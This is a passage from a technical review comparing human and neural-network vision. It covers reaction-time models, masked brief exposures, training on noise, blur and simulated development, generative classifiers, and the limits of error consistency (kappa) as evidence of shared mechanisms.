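CNet did best in the benchmark but worst at predicting reaction times here, and the recurrent network did much better here than in the benchmark. The two tests used different pictures, but they also measured different abilities, since a network can match people's average accuracy at every deadline without taking longer on the same pictures as people do.

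The percentages in the table pool all four combinations of noise and instruction, so part of each correlation arises because strong noise slows both people and models. Correlations within each combination were lower, but RTNet still predicted reaction times better than the other models in all four. This is good evidence for accumulation as a model of how long people take to recognise digits. Rafiei and colleagues adjusted the noise for each model until its accuracy matched that of people, so the results don't show whether RTNet tolerates noise as people do. They have not shown that the results extend to photographs or blur.

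They also raise a biological objection to early exits. Signals from the eye reach the last stage of the visual hierarchy in 70 to 100 ms, but human decisions can take from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds. A single pass through the layers is too quick to explain this range. Even so, the depth at which a network settles on its answer can correlate with human reaction time. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) used a 24-layer transformer to find the odd one out among pictures of three-dimensional objects. The layer at which the right answer emerged and remained stable correlated at 0.80 with people's reaction times, which rose by about 31 ms per layer. The reported statistics imply that this correlation was calculated from 19 averages, so the correlation for single trials could be much lower.

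Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, took the approach based on uncertainty. They trained a recurrent network so that its activity settles down instead of changing indefinitely, and so that its output expresses how much evidence it has for each answer. Their measure ξ is the area under the curve of uncertainty ε over the whole run, from time 0 to T:

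$$\xi=\int_0^T \varepsilon(t)\,dt$$

The network was not trained on human reaction times. Its ξ correlated with them at 0.31 both when the task was to say whether two dots lay on the same object and when it was to predict which basket a falling ball would land in. In mazes, ξ rose with the length of the path, as reaction times do in people. The correlation was only 0.19 for telling natural from man-made scenes, the task closest to image categorisation, so ξ explained less than 4% of the variation in reaction time between scenes. The main experiments did not include noise or blur.

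A conference abstract, *Integrating vision and decision-making models with end-to-end trainable recurrent neural networks*, reports that a reaction-time function based on the 2023 work failed to reproduce the spread of human reaction times and that a drift-diffusion stage fitted the data much better. In *RTify*, Cheng, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) instead trained the number of recurrent steps to match human reaction times. This may well improve the fit, but the match then comes partly from that training, so it is no longer a prediction from the visual task alone.

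Many of these correlations could arise simply because hard pictures slow down any observer. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte, 2026) addresses this problem with a recurrent network that was penalised for each extra step during training, so it learned to use more steps only where they reduced its errors enough. The network took longer when part of the picture was covered, although its training included no covered pictures. On small photographs, its times still partly matched human reaction times after the researchers controlled for the difficulty of each picture. This control makes the result more informative than a plain correlation, although the network's five steps measure time only coarsely.

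### Very short exposures

Experimenters can test ideas about timing even with a network that has no reaction time, by varying how long people see the picture. Although people and networks tend to fail on different degraded pictures, feedforward networks might still be a good model of the first wave of activity in the human visual system, and people's answers might diverge only later, when feedback and memory play a part. Klein and colleagues call this the reconciliation hypothesis, because it would reconcile the low agreement on errors with the networks' success at predicting brain activity. It implies that κ should peak at a short exposure that lets people see the picture but leaves little time for later processing.

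Their 2026 experiment tested this with six exposures from 8.3 ms (one monitor frame) to 267 ms, each followed by a 200 ms mask. Only eight or nine people took part (the paper gives both numbers), but each completed 5,760 trials. They chose among eight categories on a touchscreen and had to answer within 800 ms after the picture disappeared. The pictures were clean, had uniform noise of up to ±0.5, or had a 5-pixel blur, which halves the amplitude at about 8 cycles per image. The researchers compared people's answers at each exposure with a single set of answers from each of ten networks, ranging from AlexNet to CLIP-type models.

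People categorised 40% of pictures correctly when shown them for 17 ms, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. At 267 ms, they were correct on 95% of clean pictures, 91% of noisy ones and 87% of blurred ones. For noisy and blurred pictures, agreement (κ) between people and networks was about 0 at 8.3 ms, when people could barely see the picture, and rose with exposure time. It did not peak at a short exposure or exceed the values from earlier work with 200 ms exposures. From 17 ms onwards, people also agreed more with each other than with the networks. Klein and colleagues conclude that late processing cannot explain the differences between people and networks.

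The absence of a peak counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis. But a difference in accuracy between people and networks limits how high κ can be, and the limit was much lower at short exposures. The more modern networks were about 85% correct on the degraded pictures. If people are 40% correct, κ with such a network cannot exceed 0.21, whereas at 267 ms the limit is about 0.8. Part of the rise in κ may therefore have come from people's accuracy approaching that of the networks, which could have hidden a peak. The older networks were much less accurate on degraded pictures, so a fairer test would use the existing data to compare people at each exposure with whichever network is closest in accuracy.

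Blurred pictures needed longer exposures than noisy ones, although the two were almost equally easy at 267 ms. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain processes coarse structure first, which predicts that a short exposure would affect blurred pictures least. Klein and colleagues suggest that the brain may need feedback to fill in the missing detail. Such a strong blur may also leave only weak evidence, which takes longer to accumulate.

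Short exposures also leave considerable time for processing. The median reaction time was 694 ms from the picture's appearance. People took 367 ms when they only had to tap a highlighted button, which leaves about 330 ms for recognition. Picture-specific signals take at least 100 ms to reach the late visual areas, so Klein and colleagues estimate that at most about 200 ms is available for feedback.

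That figure comes from a median, so it is not a true maximum, and half of the answers took longer. The subtraction also counts some delays twice, because people have to see the highlighted button before they can tap it, and preparing a movement can overlap with recognition. In support of their conclusion, Klein and colleagues found similar results when they kept only the faster half of the answers, which were 80 ms quicker on average.

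Rafiei and colleagues say a signal takes about 10 ms to pass from one visual area to the next, so even 200 ms would allow about 20 such steps and therefore several rounds of feedback. The experiment shows that shortening the exposure does not make people's errors more like those of networks, but it can't show that the differences already exist in the first wave of activity. Klein and colleagues suggest recording brain activity or having people answer with an eye movement, since both could reveal a decision before much feedback occurs.

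## What happens when the model's training or input is changed

Existing models usually differ in many ways. If a vision transformer makes more human-like errors than a convolutional network, the cause could be its architecture, training pictures or training objective. An experiment that changes only one of these is a better test of a proposed cause.

Shao and colleagues' study shows how misleading it can be to compare finished models. They estimated how much brain-aligned and control networks relied on each frequency band by measuring how much of the energy in the alterations that fooled each network fell in that band. Networks that relied more on the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image were more robust to such alterations, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Yet training networks to rely on this band, by scrambling the phases of all other frequencies in 30 or 50% of the training pictures, did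 not make them more robust. Reliance on the band was probably a by-product of whatever made the brain-aligned networks robust.

### Training on noise

Jang and colleagues first measured how people and standard networks differ in their tolerance of noise. Twenty people and eight networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, categorised 800 greyscale pictures in white or spatially correlated noise. The threshold was the picture's weight w in the mixture of picture and noise at which accuracy reached 50%, so a lower threshold means more tolerance of noise.

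| | White noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

Correlated noise was harder than white noise for people, but white noise was harder for seven of the eight networks. The networks needed a ratio of picture to noise, w/(1 − w), that was 3.4 times as high as people needed in white noise, but only 1.8 times as high in correlated noise. The networks' difficulty with white noise is surprising, because averaging neighbouring pixels would cancel much of the noise and leave the larger parts of the object intact.

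To test whether training on noise could remove the difference, the researchers further trained all layers of an ImageNet-trained VGG-19 for 20 passes through 20,800 pictures from the 16 categories. When every picture had the same strong noise, the network got better at that noise but worse at clean pictures. Mixing in clean pictures fixed this. Noise at w = 0.2 worked best, and at 0.1 the pictures were too hard to learn from. They trained the final network on clean pictures and both kinds of noise, with w from 0.2 to 0.99. A control network had the same amount of extra training on clean pictures only, so extra training on the 16 categories can't explain the differences between the two networks.

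The noise-trained network tolerated both kinds of noise better than any of the 20 people. Correlated noise now impaired it more than white noise did, as it does in people. This reversal is limited evidence of human-like processing, because any observer that has learned to cope with noise might find correlated noise harder. Correlated noise has structure at the same scales as the object, so averaging can't remove it.

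Training on one kind of noise did not help with the other, but it did help with some other degradations. Networks trained on white noise and clean pictures did well on salt-and-pepper noise, whereas Geirhos and colleagues had found in 2018 that a network trained on one kind of noise did poorly on another. Their network was trained from scratch on noisy pictures alone, while Jang's started from ordinary ImageNet training and was then trained on both noisy and clean pictures. Either difference could explain the better transfer. Training on correlated noise improved accuracy on high-pass pictures and lowered it somewhat on low-pass ones, presumably because such noise hides coarse structure and leaves fine detail more useful. Training on both kinds of noise improved accuracy on high-pass pictures without lowering it on low-pass ones. Another version of the network, trained on all 1,000 ImageNet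 categories, recognised vehicles in real rain, snow and fog better than a standard network did, and was equally accurate in clear weather.

A second experiment tested the networks' predictions for individual pictures. Twenty people watched each of the 800 pictures emerge from white noise, with w rising by 0.025 every 400 ms, and pressed a key when they felt able to name the object. They earned more for early correct answers. The value of w at which people recognised a picture correlated at 0.24 with the control network's threshold for that picture and at 0.53 with the noise-trained network's, which raised the variance explained from 6% to 28%. The averages of two random halves of the group correlated at 0.94, so the noise-trained network's thresholds still left most of the variation that people share unexplained. The correlations pool all 16 categories, and some of the agreement may arise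 because certain categories are harder for any observer to recognise in noise. Calculating the correlations within each category would show how well the networks predict differences between pictures of the same kind of object.

People also marked the parts of each picture that had helped them most. The researchers compared these regions with the pixels that contributed most to each network's answer. Both networks matched people well in weak noise, but only the noise-trained network did in strong noise.

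The brain-imaging experiment used 48 images of 16 pictures, each shown clean, in white noise and in correlated noise. For every pair of images, the researchers calculated how similar the responses were in each visual area of eight people's brains and in each layer of the two networks. They then correlated the brain's similarities with each network's. The two networks matched the brain equally well in the first three layers, but from the fourth layer onwards the noise-trained network matched it better, in both early and late visual areas. Noise training had also hardly changed how well the first few layers tolerated noise, so the network had not simply learned to blur its input at the start.

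The brain result is hard to interpret because the noisy pictures had w = 0.4, which is below the standard networks' average thresholds for both kinds of noise. People in the scanner could still tell animate from inanimate objects more than 95% of the time, but the control network may have been responding mostly to noise. Almost any training that let a network recognise the objects might therefore have made its responses more like the brain's. A better control would be a network that tolerates noise equally well but acquired this ability in a different way.

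The task a network learns also matters. *Investigating the impact of Gaussian noise on face recognition performance* (Jeon, Parde and Tong, 2024), a conference abstract, reports thresholds for recognising celebrities in white noise of 0.17 for people and 0.25 for an AlexNet trained on faces. For objects, the thresholds were 0.26 and 0.5. Standard networks may therefore be sensitive to noise partly because they learn ImageNet categories, for which fine texture is useful, although the face and object tests also differed in their pictures and number of choices.

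### Training on blur

Strong visual noise is uncommon in everyday life, but blur is not. Objects away from the centre of gaze have low resolution, and objects nearer or farther than the point of focus are blurred. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained eight convolutional architectures from scratch on three sets of ImageNet pictures:

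- Clear pictures only.
- Weak blur, with 69% clear pictures and the rest mostly blurred by 1 or 2 pixels. The proportions came from eye-tracking measurements of how blurred an object is just before people look at it.
- Strong blur, with equal numbers of clear pictures and pictures blurred by 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels, to imitate the loss of resolution away from the centre of gaze.

Strong blur had the larger effects. It lowered the networks' preferred frequencies and raised their shape bias to just over 60%, compared with about 96% in people. Blur training improved accuracy on 14 of 19 kinds of degradation, including several types of pixel noise that the networks had never seen. Strong blur did not help with fog, frost, snow or reduced contrast. Blur training also widened the range of frequencies that units in most of the networks responded to. This is some evidence against the proposal that networks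 need a narrower frequency band to become more human-like, although the tuning of single units is not the same as the critical band of a whole network.

Networks trained with blurred pictures predicted human brain responses better than standard networks did, even for high-pass pictures. The early visual areas responded similarly to high-pass pictures of different objects, while standard networks separated those objects clearly. Blur training improved the match by making the networks worse at distinguishing the objects. In monkeys, blur training improved predictions for neurons in the first two visual areas but not in the later ones.

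Agreement with people about individual pictures also improved, but only modestly. Wolff and colleagues note that κ for the blur-trained networks stayed well below 0.2.

The effect of training order is less clear. Jang and Tong found earlier that networks trained first on blurred pictures and then on clear ones soon lose the ability to recognise blurred ones. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found that mixing sharp and blurred pictures throughout training gave the most human-like tolerance of blur, and that moving from blurred to sharp was not very beneficial. It also found that blur training hardly improved the networks' use of global shape.

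### Imitating visual development

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) obtained much larger changes in shape bias. They fitted curves to published measurements of how human vision develops from birth to age 25, and used the curves to degrade a network's training pictures. As the simulated age increased, the pictures became sharper and more colourful, and fainter frequency components became visible. To simulate low contrast sensitivity, they deleted every frequency component weaker than an age-dependent fraction of the strongest one.

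A ResNet-50 trained normally on 1.5 million pictures had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. One developmental schedule raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. Another raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, and a third raised shape bias to 0.90. The researchers had chosen the three schedules for their shape bias and accuracy on a smaller collection of pictures. They then applied them to the larger one without further tuning, so selection is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

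They also trained networks with each part of the schedule separately:

| Part of visual development in the training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Sharpness only | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast only | 0.73 |
| Sharpness, colour and contrast | 0.85 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that contrast sensitivity drives shape bias more than blur does, but their experiment doesn't compare the two fairly. The weakest components of photographs are mostly at high frequencies, so deleting them is a kind of low-pass filtering that spares strong edges. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than sharpness, as Lu and colleagues point out, so the networks spent more of their training on pictures with reduced contrast than on blurred ones. The brief exposure to blur may explain why sharpness alone had so little effect here, while blur had a larger effect in Jang and Tong's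 experiment, which used blurred pictures throughout training. A fair comparison would give each degradation the same share of the training and remove the same amount of detail. Lu and colleagues also trained only one network for each combination.

Another control shuffled the simulated ages, so the network trained on the same degradations in random order. Shape bias was lower than with the natural order, particularly in the middle and later stages of training. This differs from the earlier finding that order hardly matters for blur, possibly because contrast sensitivity develops slowly. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) extends the approach to networks that learn from videos without labels, and reports that simulations of early colour vision, sharpness and smooth motion each made them more robust to degraded pictures.

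Networks with high shape bias did not always recognise shapes well. Lu and colleagues tested this with scenes whose parts together form the outline of an object. The most shape-biased developmental network named the hidden shape in 36% of these pictures, and the ordinary ResNet-50 in 9%. A network trained on pictures with altered textures scored only 14%, although such networks do well on the standard test of shape bias. The multimodal models Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both since superseded, scored 21% and 15%.

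### The claim about generative models

Changing how a network is trained can take weeks of computing and affect every layer. Wolff and colleagues instead left trained models unchanged and blurred the test pictures to challenge a claim about a different kind of model.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three image generators into classifiers. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture of a dog, the program adds noise to it and uses the generator to reconstruct it from the description "A bad photo of a dog", then repeats this for each of the other categories. It chooses the category whose reconstructions are closest to the original. The third generator, Parti, directly calculates how probable the picture is under each description.

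Imagen had a κ of 0.31 with people, the highest of any model at the time, and a shape bias of 0.99. Jaini and colleagues treated this as support for generative models of human vision, an idea that goes back to Helmholtz's 19th-century proposal that the brain infers the likely causes of what the eye receives. They also acknowledged that the models differed in size, training data and input resolution.

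Wolff and colleagues focused on resolution. The version of Imagen in the 2023 study shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes all detail above 32 cycles per image. They therefore shrank pictures to 64 × 64 pixels, enlarged them again, and gave them to a large CLIP-type model, which has no generative objective. In another test they applied a Gaussian blur of 2.5 pixels, which halves the amplitude at about 17 cycles per image.

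| Observer | Test pictures | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Original | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | Shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion | Resized to 512 × 512 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Parti | Resized to 256 × 256 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| CLIP-type model | Original | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP-type model | Shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
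| CLIP-type model | Blurred by 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

When its input lost as much resolution as Imagen's, the CLIP-type model agreed with people more than Imagen did. This level of agreement therefore does not require a generative objective, and Imagen's lead over the other generators is no longer evidence for one. Blurring raised κ on all 17 kinds of picture in the benchmark and for most of the other models Wolff and colleagues tested, but κ fell again with stronger blur.

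Imagen's generative objective may still contribute something despite this result. Testing that would require two models with the same architecture, training pictures and resolution, only one of them generative. Shape bias also needs a further explanation, because Stable Diffusion and Parti scored above 0.9 without shrinking the pictures to 64 × 64. A simple next step would be to blur the pictures for Stable Diffusion and check whether its κ rises.

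The wording of the prompt can also change shape bias. In the 2023 study, a smaller CLIP model had a shape bias of 0.80 with one description per category and 0.57 when the researchers averaged over 80 descriptions. The generators used only one description, so part of their lead in shape bias over the usual CLIP score came from the prompt.

Wolff and colleagues argue that blurring the test pictures works better than training on blur, perhaps because a network trained to cope with blur no longer makes the errors that blur causes in people. But the evidence comes from different models. A factorial experiment could settle the question by training one architecture on either clear or blurred pictures and testing each version on both.

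### Does the blur imitate human vision?

Wolff and colleagues propose that blurring helps because it gives the model roughly the image that reaches the human visual cortex. The eye's optics and the first stages of neural processing weaken fine detail. When images are shown for 200 ms, as in the benchmark, human contrast sensitivity shifts towards lower frequencies, and its curve resembles a low-pass filter. The best-fitting Gaussian for this curve has a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that gave the highest κ.

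The match is less precise than it sounds. Wolff and colleagues weighted each frequency in the fit by its power in natural pictures, about 1/f². This puts two-thirds of the weight below 1 cycle per degree and only about 5% above 6 cycles per degree, roughly where the blur halves the amplitude. The part of the curve that distinguishes one blur from another therefore has little effect on the fit. However, they report that the best width barely changed when they altered the weighting.

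Using the contrast sensitivity curve itself as the filter gave stronger evidence. The curve came from measurements published in 1979 and was not adjusted to fit the categorisation data, yet it produced a κ of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from that of the best Gaussian. But shrinking the pictures produced 0.35 with no model of human vision, so many low-pass filters may work about equally well.

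Another problem with the reasoning is that contrast sensitivity describes the faintest stripes people can detect, while most of the visible structure in a photograph is far above that limit, where perceived contrast depends much less on frequency. Wolff and colleagues also cite evidence that some networks already have contrast sensitivity like that of people with unlimited viewing time. If so, the filter should correct only for the difference between long and short exposures, because applying the whole curve would count part of the loss twice.

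Changing the viewing distance would test whether human contrast sensitivity explains why a blur of 2.5 pixels works best for the model. If people sat half as far from the screen, each picture would cover twice the angle, so the same limit in cycles per degree would correspond to twice as many cycles per image. The best blur should then be about half as wide, or 1.25 pixels. If it stayed at 2.5 pixels, contrast sensitivity would be a poor explanation.

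### How much comes from matching human accuracy?

Blurring lowered the CLIP-type model's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, which is exactly the human average. Because κ depends on accuracy, some of the gain could come from this match. A formula that Wolff and colleagues derive helps to check:

$$\kappa=\frac{2(r-pq)}{p+q-2pq}$$

Here p is the model's accuracy, q is the person's, and r is the proportion of pictures that both get right. Suppose we lower the unblurred model's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72 by changing randomly chosen right answers to wrong ones. This multiplies both p and r by 0.72/0.78. If the person's accuracy is 0.72, κ falls from 0.28 to 0.24.

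Random extra errors can never be expected to raise a positive κ, whatever the two accuracies are, because they shrink its numerator while the denominator either shrinks by a smaller proportion or grows. Lower accuracy alone therefore can't explain the increase to 0.37, so blurring must have made the model's errors coincide more with people's.

Results from existing models support this. The smaller CLIP model had an accuracy of 0.71 with the 80 descriptions and no blur, but a κ of only 0.28. A vision transformer trained on a large version of ImageNet had an accuracy of 0.73 and a κ of 0.21. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the models differ in other ways and because a model can match average human accuracy while being more accurate than people on some kinds of picture and less accurate on others.

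Other ways of making the task harder might still raise κ as much as blur does. Some objects are difficult for any observer, and a model will tend to fail on those first as the pictures get worse. An accuracy-matched control would replace blur with noise or reduced contrast, adjusted until the model was exactly as accurate in each condition as the blurred model. If κ also rose to about 0.37, the general difficulty of the pictures would explain the gain. If it stayed near 0.28, the loss of fine detail would be the more likely cause. Wolff and colleagues tested high-pass filtering, which produced low values of κ, but it also reduced accuracy so much that κ could not have been high.

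### A filter fitted to the human answers

To test whether a different filter would work even better, Wolff and colleagues used a program to adjust the amplitude of each frequency so that the CLIP-type model's right and wrong answers resembled people's. This again produced mainly a low-pass filter, with a κ of 0.38.

The filter had more adjustable values (12,544) than the benchmark had pictures (fewer than 12,000). Wolff and colleagues reduced the risk of overfitting by smoothing the filter and penalising large values, but they used all the pictures both to fit the filter and to calculate its κ. They also chose the strengths of the smoothing and the penalty that gave the highest κ. The κ of 0.38 therefore measures how well the filter can fit these answers, and it would probably be lower for new pictures or new people. The advantage of 0.01 over the Gaussian is not evidence that the learned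 filter is better.

The low-pass shape is more credible than the score, because simple blurring also worked. The penalty may still have helped to remove the faint high frequencies, since it pushes every value towards zero unless the frequency is useful enough to keep. Fitting the filter on 16 of the benchmark's 17 experiments and testing it on the one left out, for each experiment in turn, would show whether both the shape and the gain persist. Overfitting is a much smaller concern for the Gaussian, which has only one adjustable value, although that value, 2.5 pixels, was also chosen using the test data.

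### The trade-off between accuracy and κ

The benchmark rewards models for high accuracy as well as for high κ, but no model can reach the maximum of both. A model that is always right has a κ of 0 with everyone. Wolff and colleagues calculated the best possible combinations from the human answers, without using a model:

1. For one condition, such as one level of noise, they fixed the number of pictures, k, that an imaginary observer gets right.
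2. They ranked the pictures by how many people had got them right, with an adjustment for each person's accuracy.
3. They marked the top k pictures as right and the others as wrong, which gives the highest possible average κ for that k.
4. They repeated this for every k and every condition, and combined the results.

The highest average κ was 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67. Any higher accuracy requires a lower κ, and the line through the best combinations of the two is called the Pareto frontier. The blurred CLIP-type model is far below this line, with a κ of 0.37 at an accuracy of 0.72.

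The maximum is well above the average κ of 0.43 between people because the imaginary observer can make only the errors that people share. Suppose that three people each miss 20 of 100 pictures, of which 10 are the same for all three and the other 10 are different for each person. The κ between any two of them is 0.38. An observer who misses only the 10 shared pictures has a κ of 0.62 with each person. (Wolff and colleagues illustrate the point with one person who is always right and another who is always wrong, but κ with either of them is always 0.)

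A real model is unlikely to reach a κ of 0.674, however closely it resembles human vision. That limit was calculated by choosing the best answers based on the responses of the same few people they were scored against, so it is inflated by errors that those people shared by chance. Choosing the answers based on the responses of all but one person, then calculating κ with the person left out, would give a more realistic limit.

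A machine that is more accurate than people does not necessarily use different features. Wolff and colleagues assume that it must, and so suspect that the trade-off is not just arithmetical. But a person who looks at a noisy picture for two seconds will usually be more accurate than someone who sees it for 200 ms before a mask. The κ between them may be low because one of them makes few errors, even if both recognise the object by the same features.

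## What agreement shows about shared mechanisms

Two observers can also rely on different features and still fail on the same pictures. Suppose fog hides both the outline and the texture of the object in 20 of 100 photographs and leaves both visible in the rest. An observer who relies on outlines and one who relies on textures will miss the same 20 pictures, so κ is 1. Whether the two observers "see alike" depends on which of four claims a researcher is making.

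| Claim | Usual evidence | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same averages in each condition | Accuracy at each noise level or in each frequency band | Which pictures each observer gets wrong |
| Same errors on individual pictures | Error consistency (κ) | The features behind each answer |
| Same image information | Masking, or pictures that set one feature against another | The steps that lead from the features to an answer |
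| Same internal process | Timing, recordings and changes made inside the system | The physical parts that carry out the steps |

The low κ between people and models of similar accuracy shows that they can be right about equally often yet make different errors. Accuracy is an even weaker guide to the features an observer uses. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, tested this with drawings in which distracting lines surrounded a main outline that was either closed or open. People were 88% correct. A ResNet-50 network trained on such drawings was 99.95% correct, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed in thickness or colour, so its high score did not show that it had learned what a closed outline is.

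The researchers then trained BagNet, a network that can only use patches of 33 × 33 pixels, so it can't follow an outline. It still got close to 90% right. The distracting lines were all longer than a patch, so a loose end on a short line revealed that the main outline was open. BagNet failed on drawings with short distracting lines, but ResNet-50 did well on them, so ResNet-50 did not depend much on this clue. High accuracy on the task therefore didn't require following the outline, and the two networks reached it in different ways.

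Agreement about individual pictures can mislead in the same way. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which Dujmović and colleagues added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, in a position that revealed its category. A network trained on these pictures learned to use the patches. The researchers then compared the network's responses to each pair of pictures with those of a monkey's visual cortex. For some arrangements of the patches, the match was as good as for a network trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers had chosen those arrangements to imitate the distances between categories in the monkey's brain, so the result shows that a misleading match is possible, but not how often one arises by accident.

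Even observers who use the same information may process it differently. Funke and colleagues point out that any network with feedback that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a longer network without feedback. For example, five cycles through one layer become five layers with the same weights. The two versions give identical answers to every picture, so comparing their answers cannot show which one has feedback.

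### The argument from image information

Ashtiani and colleagues did not infer from the match between people and their two patch-comparing models that people compare patches too. They inferred that the human accuracy pattern comes mainly from the information in each frequency band. The strongest version of this argument uses an ideal observer, whose accuracy is the upper limit for people and models alike. For a choice between two known patterns A and B in white noise with standard deviation σ, its sensitivity is

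$$d'_{\text{ideal}}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\sum_k |A_k-B_k|^2}$$

where A_k and B_k are the strengths of frequency component k in the two patterns, scaled so that the noise is equal in every component. Filtering the patterns before adding the noise shrinks some of the differences in the sum, so it can only lower sensitivity. Photographs of ducks vary far more than one fixed pattern, but the principle is the same, because no later processing can restore information that the picture has lost.

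Real observers don't use all the available information. Their efficiency, (d′/d′_ideal)², is the fraction of the ideal observer's squared sensitivity that they achieve. Suppose that d′_ideal for telling ducks from cars is 3 using coarse structure and 2 using fine detail, while for telling ducks from pigeons it is 1 and 2 respectively.

| Observer | Duck or car, coarse | Duck or car, fine | Duck or pigeon, coarse | Duck or pigeon, fine |
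|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 93.3% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| 25% efficient | 77.3% | 69.1% | 59.9% | 69.1% |

These invented numbers reproduce the order that Ashtiani and colleagues found. Accuracy at telling ducks from cars falls from coarse to fine detail, accuracy at telling ducks from pigeons rises, and the two are equal in fine detail. Any observer whose efficiency is equal in all four conditions will show this order, whatever it does internally. If people, patch-matching programs and deep networks waste information in different ways but still show the same order, it probably comes from the pictures they share rather than from a coincidence between their internal workings.

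Ashtiani and colleagues did not calculate an ideal observer, so the argument depends on how different their models were. Both models were very different from the human brain but fairly similar to each other. A tendency shared by all patch-matching programs could have produced the pattern in both, so the two models are not fully independent tests.

When people confused ducks with pigeons in the low band, their errors reflected the limits of human sensitivity as well as the information in the picture. The low-pass filter used by Ashtiani and colleagues falls off gradually, so it weakens much of the fine detail without removing it. In a noise-free picture, an ideal observer could amplify much of that detail again, within the limits set by the rounding of brightness values, but it was too faint for people to use.

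Departures from the ideal observer's performance are the best evidence about the human observer. If human efficiency is the same in every condition, the pictures alone explain the pattern of accuracy, but any variation in efficiency must be explained by something about the observer. For example, Conrey and Gold found that people come closer to the ideal in low-pass noise than in high-pass noise. A model that reproduced those differences in efficiency would be more interesting than one that reproduced the raw accuracies.

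The argument also weakens any claim that the model works like human vision. If the pictures produce the pattern in almost any competent observer, then a patch-matching program, a convolutional network and a multimodal language model will all show it, and we can't use the match to determine which of them, if any, resembles a person. A researcher who uses the match as evidence that the pattern comes from the pictures can't also use it as strong evidence for a shared mechanism.

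### Why accuracy cannot reveal the order of processing

Ashtiani and colleagues also conclude that the superordinate level comes first, but accuracy cannot establish this order. If coarse and fine evidence are independent, their squared sensitivities add up. With the invented numbers, an observer who uses both therefore reaches a d′ of √(9 + 4), or 3.6, for ducks and cars, and √(1 + 4), or 2.2, for ducks and pigeons, whichever evidence the observer processes first.

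The order in which an observer processes coarse structure and fine detail matters only if something interrupts the observer halfway. At that point, an observer who started with coarse structure would have a d′ of 3 for the superordinate distinction between ducks and cars, but only 1 for ducks and pigeons. An observer who started with fine detail would have a d′ of 2 for both. The same accuracies in each band are compatible with both outcomes, and a model that gives only a final answer cannot be used to distinguish them.

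The models therefore support the conclusion that, if coarse information arrives first, people should be able to tell animals from cars before they can tell ducks from pigeons. Evidence that coarse information does arrive first has to come from reaction times, interrupted trials or brain recordings.

### How much a match should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows how much a match should count as evidence. Compare the hypothesis that a person and a model share a mechanism with the hypothesis that they show the same pattern only because of the information in the pictures:

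$$\frac{P(\text{shared}\mid\text{pattern})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{pattern})}=\frac{P(\text{shared})}{P(\text{image})}\times\frac{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{shared})}{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{image})}$$

If we start from even odds, and a pattern has a probability of 0.9 under a shared mechanism and 0.8 under image information alone, the odds become 0.9/0.8, or 1.125 to 1. Belief in a shared mechanism rises only from 50% to 53%. A stranger pattern might have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05. Starting again from even odds, the odds would become 10 to 1 and belief would rise to 91%, even though a shared mechanism had only an even chance of producing the pattern.

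| Probability if the mechanism is shared | Probability from image information alone | Belief if the pattern appears | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 91% | 34% |

Reaching 91% would take 20 independent patterns of the 0.9-and-0.8 kind. Accuracies at 20 noise levels would not count as 20 patterns, because the fall in accuracy as noise increases is a single pattern.

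These probabilities are invented, and the hardest one to estimate is the probability of a match without a shared mechanism. We can estimate it by running the same test on several models that clearly don't work like people. If eight out of ten still show the pattern, the estimate is about 0.8. Klein and colleagues included BagNet among their ten networks for this kind of check, because it cannot use the overall shape of an object. BagNet made the least human-like errors on blurred pictures, which is what we would expect if κ is sensitive to differences in mechanism. But BagNet was also inaccurate on degraded pictures, and low accuracy by itself lowers κ, so the result is weaker evidence of that sensitivity than it first appears.

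In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that agreement is poor evidence for a claim if the test had practically no chance of exposing a false one. In her example, people and networks both learned, from labelled examples, categories that depend on how the parts of an object are arranged. When the experimenters kept the parts but swapped their positions, so that what had been above was now below, people changed their answers and the networks did not.

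Degraded pictures could provide equally severe tests if the information in them supported more than one answer. An experimenter could combine the coarse structure of a duck with the fine detail of a pigeon and adjust the contrast until an ideal observer would be undecided. Because the picture would not determine the answer, it would be more surprising if a model switched from "duck" to "pigeon" at the same contrast as people. Funke and colleagues describe another method, developed by Golan and colleagues, of creating pictures that two models classify differently and then asking people which model is right.

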